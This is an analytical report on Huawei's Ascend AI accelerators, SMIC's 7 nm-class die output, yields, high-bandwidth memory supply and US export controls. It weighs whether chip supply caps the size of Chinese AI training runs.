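# Huawei Ascend chip production and the limit it sets on Chinese AI training runs

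## What the supply argument claims and the terms it uses

Ascend is a family of chips that Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs for training and running AI models. It is China's main domestic alternative to the chips of Nvidia, the American company that supplies about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States restricts what Huawei can buy from foreign chip factories and memory makers, so Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain that is smaller and less advanced than Nvidia's. Ascend made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

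Many people infer from this position that there must be a limit to the size of model Chinese developers can train. They reason that China can make only so many AI chips a year and one developer can use only some of them on one model, so the amount of computation used to train that model has a maximum. This report calls that reasoning the supply argument. It relies on quantities that are easy to confuse (dies with finished chips, peak speed with useful speed), so this section defines the terms first.

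### What an accelerator consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon or the finished device with everything attached. A chip factory starts from wafers, thin discs of silicon that are typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The factory prints many copies of a circuit on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Defects make some dies useless, and the share that works is called the yield.

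The dies that do the arithmetic are called compute dies. Their largest practical size is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production, so designers who want more arithmetic in one device place several dies side by side. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, and the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, each hold two compute dies. The number of these dies is therefore about double the number of finished devices, and a headline figure for "chips" can be off by a factor of two if it doesn't specify which is being counted.

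Compute dies sit idle unless they receive data quickly enough. In leading AI chips, the data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) stacked and placed right beside the compute dies. The memory stacks and compute dies rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of tiny copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, joins two compute dies with eight stacks of HBM. The whole assembly is called the package, and the packaged device is called the accelerator, or unit.

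Huawei has some choice in which memory it uses. It sells the 950 in two versions with the same compute die. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second between the memory and compute dies, while the 950PR moves only 1.6, probably because Huawei gave it a cheaper, slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, according to Epoch AI. The 950PR has the same peak computing speed, but will reach it less often on work that needs a lot of data.

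### Training runs, FLOP and number formats

In a training run, a developer passes a very large body of data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its predictions improve. Thousands of accelerator chips share the work for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations they perform, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one multiplication or one addition. Chips mostly do the two as a pair, in a step called multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

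There are two ways to arrive at the total. Starting from the model, a common rule of thumb takes six operations for every parameter and every token of training text (a token is a word or part of one), so a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. Starting from the hardware, the sum is:

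training compute = accelerators × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough for the model just described. The supply argument starts from the hardware that factories can deliver.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Fewer bits mean less precision, and as a rough rule each halving of the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. These are "dense" figures, which exclude the extra speed Nvidia's hardware can gain by skipping zeros when at least two in every four values are zero.

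Comparing chip speeds across different number formats is a common mistake. In FP8, Huawei's 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, about half the H100's 1,979 trillion. The two chips look equal only if the 950's FP4 speed, 2,000 trillion, is compared with the H100's FP8 speed.

### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

Analysts compare and add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense FP8 performance by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, so one Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 H100e. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its peak FP16 performance by 989 trillion instead. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to count 650,000 910Cs as about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each.

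The 910C therefore counts for 50% more than the newer 950. Part of this gap is real, because Huawei gave the 950 much smaller compute dies. But the 910C's rating also assumes that both it and the H100 are working in FP16. An H100 runs twice as fast in FP8, while a 910C gets no matching gain, so for a developer who trains in FP8, a 910C is equivalent to closer to 0.38 of an H100.

The conversion uses only arithmetic speed. The clearest example of what this leaves out is memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but with very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though it says in the same article that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. This distortion tends to grow over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16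 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double.

Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking and software. The H800, another of Nvidia's chips for China, had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and ChinaTalk counts each one as a full H100. Huawei's programming layer, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further behind Nvidia's in use than their H100-equivalents suggest.

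H100-equivalents overstate Huawei's capacity by ignoring its weak software, but understate it somewhat by ignoring memory. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, its 2028 output will be roughly 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic and 3.2% by memory bandwidth. Training depends more on arithmetic than serving does, so H100-equivalents are a reasonable first measure for training runs, provided that the calculation accounts for utilisation separately.

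### The US controls that matter

In 2020 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over any firm anywhere that uses American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, although Huawei later obtained a stock of TSMC dies indirectly. In October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the restriction to the modified versions that Nvidia designed to stay just under the limits. The US government also worked with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out this sequence. Epoch AI estimates that without the most advanced machines, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker,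 will be unable to exceed the transistor density of a 5 nm-class process until at least the end of the decade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted memory last. On 2 December 2024 it introduced controls on HBM made in foreign factories as well as American ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The same package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

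Controls on finished chips have since loosened. The Bureau approved H20 sales in August 2025, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

### The argument in five premises

1. The scarcest input sets how many accelerators China can make. Every unit needs compute dies, memory and a package, and surplus dies are no use without memory to put beside them. Epoch AI takes HBM to be the scarcest input at present. In late November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Dies look more plentiful. The research firm behind SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that its baseline for Ascend needs at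 most 20,000 wafers a month, out of an advanced capacity at SMIC of at least 45,000.

2. Huawei's roadmap does not lift that limit before 2029. Huawei plans to double the performance of each accelerator in each of the next two generations. SMIC's process will hardly get denser in that time, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies and from more dies in each package, which use up more silicon per unit and are harder to assemble without faults. Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack compute dies vertically, and that reaches the Ascend line only in 2030.

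3. One developer can gather only part of the output. Huawei keeps some accelerators for its own data centres and sells the rest to competing customers. Those customers need many of them to serve existing models.

4. A cluster delivers only part of its peak. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on measuring hardware, lists among the shortcomings of datasheet speeds that they are peak figures. In a run on tens of thousands of accelerators, compute dies spend part of their time waiting for data from elsewhere in the cluster. Immature software adds to the loss, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

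5. Foreign chips do not fill the gap. Chinese developers also use Nvidia hardware that they bought legally, acquired from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. The argument needs these sources to be too small, too scattered or too insecure to support a larger run than domestic chips could.

If all five hold, the number of accelerators Chinese industry can produce limits the size of Chinese training runs.

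The first four premises amount to two short calculations. Output comes from a minimum:

units per year = the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2), (working memory ÷ memory per unit) and (packages that survive assembly)

The size of the run comes from a product:

largest run = units in service × one developer's share × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Chip production is limited by the scarcest input. If that is memory, an error in the estimate of SMIC's wafer capacity doesn't matter unless the correct figure would make dies scarcer than memory. The size of a training run is estimated by multiplying production by the share of chips used and their utilisation, so an error in any of these changes the result proportionally. Doubling both the true share and the true utilisation makes the estimated run four times too large, even if the production figure is right. Public debate focuses mostly on production,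 but errors in the less studied terms can change the answer just as much.

The scarcest input can also change. Epoch AI expects the constraint on Huawei to start shifting by 2028 from HBM supply to the amount of arithmetic Huawei can pair with each gigabyte of HBM. Premise 1 would still hold after that shift, but it would no longer be possible to forecast Huawei's output simply by extending the growth of Chinese memory production.

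Premises 1 and 5 also do not cleanly separate domestic from foreign supply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet The Information that Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on South Korean memory and that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The December 2024 rule bans exports of standalone HBM, but the legal status of a finished package depends on its processor, so smugglers attach good memory to a deliberately weak processor and have the memory removed in China. This memory raises the output of accelerators counted as domestic. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

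A claim about China's relative position is also different from a claim about a maximum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, states that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Even if that is correct, it doesn't establish how large a model Huawei's chips could train, because a small fraction of Nvidia's output is still a lot of hardware. The article also estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If so, the maximum depends on export policy, which bears more directly on premise 5.

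### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Writers on the subject use "ceiling", or words like it, for three quantities of very different size.

The production ceiling is the number of accelerators that Chinese industry can make in a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, foreign parts included.

The ownership ceiling is the total compute that Chinese organisations own, from every source and every year. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, half of them in domestic chips. Including compute that Chinese firms can access in data centres abroad raises the total to 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Such access differs from ownership, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

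The supply argument is about the single-run ceiling, which is the most computation that one developer can put into one model. The hardware available for a single run is far smaller than Huawei's total output. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The present figure is about 9% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. It is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

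The size of a site is only a rough guide to the size of a training run, because a developer may get only part of a site or may link several. The largest domestic run may also be hard to verify from outside. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question. A cluster that runs for twice as long performs twice as many operations, so a single-run ceiling in FLOP means little without a stated limit on how many months the developer is willing to wait.

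## Compute dies: the stock made at TSMC and the output of SMIC

Huawei has had two sources of compute dies for its Ascend accelerators. TSMC made at least two million in Taiwan before it stopped supplying the buyer, and SMIC makes more in Shanghai every month. The TSMC dies are a fixed stock that raised Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 but adds nothing to forecasts for later years, while SMIC's production continues and can grow. Sales from 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

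### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, when the US rule took effect. Four years later, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). The 910B is the single-die predecessor of the 910C.

TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department. The die matched a design ordered by the Chinese company Sophgo, so TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to PhoneArena. Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain, said that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. But an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips "ended up in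 the hands of Huawei", according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei spent about $500 million on TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 dies of this size, which makes roughly 4 million dies, including defective ones. The yield would be 72% if 2.9 million dies worked and 50% if 2 million did. Both yields are plausible for a process that TSMC had run since 2018, so the size of the order doesn't show which estimate is right.

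To close this route, the US government ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or better to China. In January 2025 it issued the Foundry Rule, which restricts advanced production to approved chip designers. CSIS warns that an approved company could still be tempted to pass dies to Huawei, and SemiAnalysis mentioned rumours in April 2025 that wafers were still arriving.

In October 2025 TechInsights announced that it had found TSMC dies in several 910Cs it took apart (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that production and sales had since stopped. This is more consistent with Huawei using old stock than with it still receiving new dies. SemiAnalysis had already reported that every 910B and 910C that the US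 government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies.

A few opened packages suggest that SMIC made only a small share of the dies in the 910Cs that reached the market by mid-2025, though they can't show that it made none. This fits poorly with SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei may have used up the TSMC dies first and stored SMIC's newer ones, or SMIC may have made far fewer than SemiAnalysis expected.

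### How many accelerators the stock makes

The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would make 2.9 million 910Bs, or 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, which would leave about 1.1 million. At the same yield, the lower estimate of 2 million dies would make 750,000 910Cs.

Huawei has probably used most of its stock of TSMC dies. Based on SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, the accelerators Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei used about 2.6 million. If all of these came from TSMC, a stock of 2.9 million would have been nearly empty by the end of 2025, and a stock of 2 million would have run out during the year. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by June 2026. Epoch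 AI also models them as running out in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 with the memory available. At the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI assumes, those chips would need nearly 1.1 million dies, of which the TSMC stock could have supplied perhaps 300,000. If Huawei built that many chips, SMIC must have made about 800,000 large dies in 2025 and 2026.

### Making 7 nm-class dies without EUV

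The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC uses the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can draw lines no closer than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nm apart.

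SMIC makes up the difference with multi-patterning. It prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain where each line stood, which halves the spacing. This is called double patterning. Repeating the procedure, which is called quadruple patterning, halves the spacing again.

"7 nm" names a generation of processes and no longer describes any dimension on the chip. SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips since July 2021 and has improved the process in steps called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei's 2023 phone processor, the Kirin 9000s, used N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established that the Kirin 9030 uses N+3. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 also uses N+3.

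SemiAnalysis's laboratory has since taken the Kirin 9030 apart. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6, a comparable TSMC process. SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, whereas TSMC's wires are far enough apart for double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC matches N6 in density but not in cost or maturity.

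The extra patterning steps affect the supply of dies more than the density does. Each round of patterning adds coating and etching, so each machine processes fewer wafers a month, and it adds another chance to misalign one layer with the next and ruin the die. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14 nm and 7 nm lines, but that a lack of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement held back the 7 nm line. SMIC's workaround for the missing EUV machines therefore depends heavily on other equipment that it can't easily buy. The lack of inspection and measurement tools also makes it slower to find out why dies fail.

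The next step, N+4, is a smaller advance than its name suggests. Ahmad and Wagner describe how SMIC might reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, a gain of roughly 20%, by shrinking several dimensions at once and using quadruple patterning on more layers. They consider each change plausible by itself but expect making them all together to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3 did, with less margin for error. Huawei will probably first use N+4 in an Ascend chip in 2028.

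### How many wafers SMIC can start

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis puts it at 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 and expects 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. CSIS's sources put 7 nm production at 20,000 a month in early 2025. A year later, sources told the newspaper Nikkei that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some also described a target of another 500,000 by 2030.

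Part of the disagreement may arise because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity while Nikkei's sources describe output, and a line short of etching tools can have much more capacity than output. It's hard to explain the whole gap that way. Two sets of sources, a year apart, support the low figure of 20,000, so it is the safer number for a calculation about 2025 or early 2026. They also imply that output hardly grew during that year, which is a reason to doubt a fivefold rise in the next two.

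SMIC still has ways to get equipment for expansion. SemiAnalysis points out that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American equipment controls six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories use the gap to order years' worth of tools. CSIS's sources reported that Huawei had also moved stockpiled American equipment into SMIC's 7 nm plant from three other sites, including a Huawei factory in Dongguan.

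Huawei is also building its own factories. SemiAnalysis estimated that the network around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that these factories together could outproduce SMIC in 2026. Nikkei's sources gave a much more modest description in February 2026. They called one of the network's companies, PengXinWei, a base for research and pilot production, and said another, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming at processes more advanced than 10 nm. Neither description indicates large-scale production. If Huawei has been moving tools from its own sites to SMIC, adding the two capacities together would count some equipment twice.

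A second contract manufacturer, Hua Hong, is closer to production. It can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

The latest news from SMIC shows strong demand but gives little information about its output of compute dies. The company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That percentage covers all of its factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. Revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. In explaining the result, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun named power-management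 chips, specialty memory and controllers as the AI-related products that had sold better than expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). AI servers need these parts in addition to accelerators.

New capacity also takes months to show up in finished accelerators. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and having a finished accelerator, and compute wafers that go through repeated patterning could well take longer. With a five-month delay, a production line that opens in September adds nothing to that year's output. With an eight-month delay, neither does one that opens in May. A long delay doesn't lower the steady rate of production, since a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month still finishes 20,000 a month. But with an eight-month delay, it has 160,000 unfinished wafers at any time, and its engineers wait eight months to learn whether a process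 change reduced defects.

### Who else wants the wafers

Huawei's accelerators share SMIC's advanced lines with its phones. SMIC gave a fairly low share of its capacity to Ascend in 2025, which SemiAnalysis attributes to small phone processors being better business. A wafer yields enough good Ascend dies for about seven 910Cs. If used for phones, it holds about 460 dies of 137 mm², enough for about 320 phones if 70% work. At that rate, making ten million phones a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions.

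Huawei could make fewer phones without leaving China short of them, because other Chinese brands such as Xiaomi still get their processors from TSMC. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei obtains its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies. If enforcement stopped this, those chips would compete with Ascend for SMIC's wafers.

Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers also want SMIC to make their accelerators. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the limited supply of 7 nm wafers a more immediate problem for China's AI chips than design ability. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's view that logic is no longer the bottleneck, because Liang and Li compare wafers with design, not with memory, and describe the whole industry. Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer, according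 to CSIS's sources, so a shortage can be severe for smaller firms before it affects Huawei.

### From wafers to working dies

Yield depends very strongly on the size of the die. If fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a die escapes all of them is:

good share = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Doubling the area squares the yield (the share of dies that are good), so 50% becomes 25%.

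SMIC doesn't publish D, but a phone chip gives an estimate. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 dies work. Each has an area of 1.37 cm², so D is −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate:

- A 910C die of 665 mm² averages 1.73 defects, and 18% of dies have none. About 80 fit on a wafer, so about 14 are good.
- A 950 die of 400 mm² averages 1.04 defects, and 35% of dies have none. About 143 fit on a wafer, so about 50 are good.

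Huawei gets 3.6 times as many good Ascend 950 dies from a wafer as 910C dies by making them 40% smaller. Each 950 die does less arithmetic, but a wafer of them supplies about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with between five and six for a wafer of 910C dies.

Some independent evidence supports these numbers. An industry source told CSIS that SMIC's yield on the large Ascend die was about 20%, close to the 18% that the formula predicts from the phone chip. CSIS also reports that TSMC's 7 nm process, around 2020, yielded 41.5% for Nvidia's 826 mm² AI chip and more than 90% for an Apple phone processor of about 83 mm². The Nvidia figure implies 0.11 defects per cm², from which the formula predicts a 92% yield for the Apple chip. By this measure, SMIC's process has about two and a half times as many defects per cm² as TSMC's had then.

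The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted partly working dies. The formula shows that this is quite possible. At 0.26 defects per cm², another 31% of the 910C's dies have exactly one defect. An AI die consists largely of identical blocks, so a manufacturer can often switch off the defective block and sell the die as a slower chip. If that saved two thirds of the dies with one defect, the usable share would rise from 18% to 38%. Nvidia sells many such chips, but CSIS reports that Huawei's customers have shown little interest in them. They might accept them in a worse shortage, and large training runs would then have to use chips of unequal speed.

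The estimate could be too low because defects tend to cluster, so several can fall on one die and leave others intact. With a standard correction for moderate clustering, the same phone yield gives about 24% for the 910C die and 39% for the 950. The estimate could also be too high, because 70% is the top of the 50–70% range that CSIS reports for phone chips. That figure is also for a chip made on N+2, while the 950 uses the newer and more difficult N+3.

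In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that N+3 yields would be too low for a viable data-centre product, because AI dies are so much larger than phone chips. According to Epoch AI, however, the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of that year. Its smaller die probably made this possible. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* had suggested that small dies and advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. The warning about yields still applies to cost, and to any later Ascend that goes back to large dies. At 0.26 defects per cm², only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

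### From working dies to accelerators

The number of accelerators equals the wafers started in a year, times the good dies on each, divided by two. This assumes Huawei tests the dies and pairs only good ones. It leaves out packaging losses, which would reduce the total by another fifth to a quarter. The last row of the table uses the defect rate that would give a 910C die the Financial Times's 40% yield.

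| Yield on a phone die | Good dies per wafer, 910C / 950 | 910Cs a year at 5,000 wafers a month | 910Cs a year at 20,000 | 950s a year at 5,000 | 950s a year at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 / 19 | 80,000 | 330,000 | 570,000 | 2.3 million |
| 60% | 7 / 32 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 970,000 | 3.9 million |
| 70% | 14 / 50 | 430,000 | 1.7 million | 1.5 million | 6.1 million |
| 83% | 32 / 82 | 960,000 | 3.8 million | 2.5 million | 9.9 million |

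The 910C column changes by a factor of nearly twelve between the top and bottom rows, and the 950 column by a little over four. Smaller dies give Huawei more units and make its output less sensitive to how well SMIC's process is running.

A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers a month could produce at most 1.6 million working dies. At realistic yields, they would produce a few hundred thousand a month, or several million a year. SemiAnalysis's widely read claim that this many wafers could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" is therefore too high, though it may have meant per year. The error doesn't affect its broader conclusion that SMIC could supply more dies than Huawei had memory for.

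The table also shows that the denser N+4 process would shrink a 950 die from 400 to about 330 mm² and raise the number of good dies per wafer from about 50 to 75, as long as defects didn't increase. If defects rose from 0.26 to 0.38 per cm², the whole gain in good dies would disappear. A rise of that size would not be surprising in the early years of a harder process.

### When compute dies would set the limit

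A million H100-equivalents takes about 3.9 million 950 dies, or 4.9 million if a fifth of the packages fail. This requires about 8,000 wafers a month for a year at the 70% phone yield, and almost 22,000 at 50%.

Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month and Huawei also makes 30 million phones a year. At the 70% yield, the phones take about 8,000 wafers a month, and the remaining 12,000 would make 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Ascend 950s a year. That is more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 with all its sources of memory. At the 50% yield, the phones take 11,000 wafers, and the rest would make only about 420,000 H100-equivalents. Compute dies, rather than memory, would then limit production unless Huawei stopped making most of its phones. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make more than 2 million H100-equivalents even at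 the 50% yield, and compute dies would no longer be the limit. All of these figures assume that Huawei gets every wafer the phones don't use, so they would be lower if Cambricon and other chip designers took a share.

Compute dies could therefore have been the limit in 2026 only if SMIC's capacity and yield were both near the bottom of the reported ranges. That is possible, but the large-die yield of about 20% is evidence against it, since a 50% yield on phone chips would imply a large-die yield of only 3%.

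The 950PR is the most likely exception because the HBM shortage doesn't restrict it. It uses slower memory, probably from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If Huawei wanted to make several million of them, it would run out of SMIC wafers or packaging capacity first.

A large inflow of foreign memory would have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents. With dies like the 950's, that would take about 89,000 wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis forecasts for all of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2027. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. It notes that Huawei could also reach the same limit without smuggling, by designing chips with more computing power for each gigabyte of memory, which would use more silicon per chip.

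Compute dies are far from scarce for accelerators that use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version with fast memory. At the 70% yield for phone chips, the compute dies for those units would take about 1,000 wafers a month.

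## High-bandwidth memory as the scarcest component

The 950DT uses so few of SMIC's wafers because China makes very little HBM to put beside the chip's compute dies. Huawei has relied so far on South Korean memory, more than half of which reached China in the last month before the US controls took full effect. That stock is nearly gone, and CXMT is only beginning to make a replacement. The number of training accelerators Huawei can build in 2027 and 2028 therefore depends mostly on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM and how much foreign memory Huawei can still smuggle in.

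### How HBM is built

An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die. It is fast because it has many connections, though each is fairly slow. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, the generation that earns most of the industry's HBM revenue. A circuit board can't hold wires that dense, so the stack has to sit on the interposer, beside the edge of the compute die. Designers need two of the die's four edges for other connections, which leaves so little room for stacks that they can only add memory by making the stacks taller.

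Every die below the top one needs vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias, to carry power and signals to the dies above. The factory etches holes into the wafer, fills them with metal and grinds away the back of the wafer until the metal shows. The ground wafer is only tens of microns thick, so it is glued to a carrier to keep it from breaking. The factory then adds solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies and bonds them on top of one another. The vias are about 40 microns apart and have to line up to within a few microns.

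The vias also take up space. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of ordinary DDR4 memory but only 0.16 into HBM3, so HBM3 needs nearly twice as much silicon for the same amount of memory.

A stack works only if every bond in it succeeds, so taller stacks fail more often. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-high stacks work and 89% of twelve-high stacks do. At 95% per bond, the figures are 66% and 54%. Patel and colleagues think the individual dies cause even more losses than the stacking, because it is hard to deliver enough power through the vias to the top of the stack. Each manufacturer keeps its via layout secret, so CXMT can't solve this problem just by buying better bonding machines.

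A manufacturer converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM mainly has to add the tools that make vias. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the machines that fill the vias and the etching machines made by the American company Lam Research, but not those made by its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and that older bonding machines can do the same work as the restricted ones, but more slowly.

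Lithography machines are another concern. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* describes them as a near-term limit on CXMT's growth that would tighten if the US Congress passed the proposed MATCH Act. But that limit applies to CXMT's total memory output, and HBM takes less than a tenth of its wafers, so CXMT could make more HBM by making less of its other memory.

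### Why training needs fast memory

An accelerator does two operations per parameter for each token, and in FP8 a parameter takes up one byte. If it fetches a parameter from memory and uses it on 4,000 tokens, it does 8,000 operations for that byte, compared with two if it uses the parameter on one token. Each second, the 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations and fetch 4 trillion bytes, so it needs to do at least 250 operations per byte to use its full computing speed.

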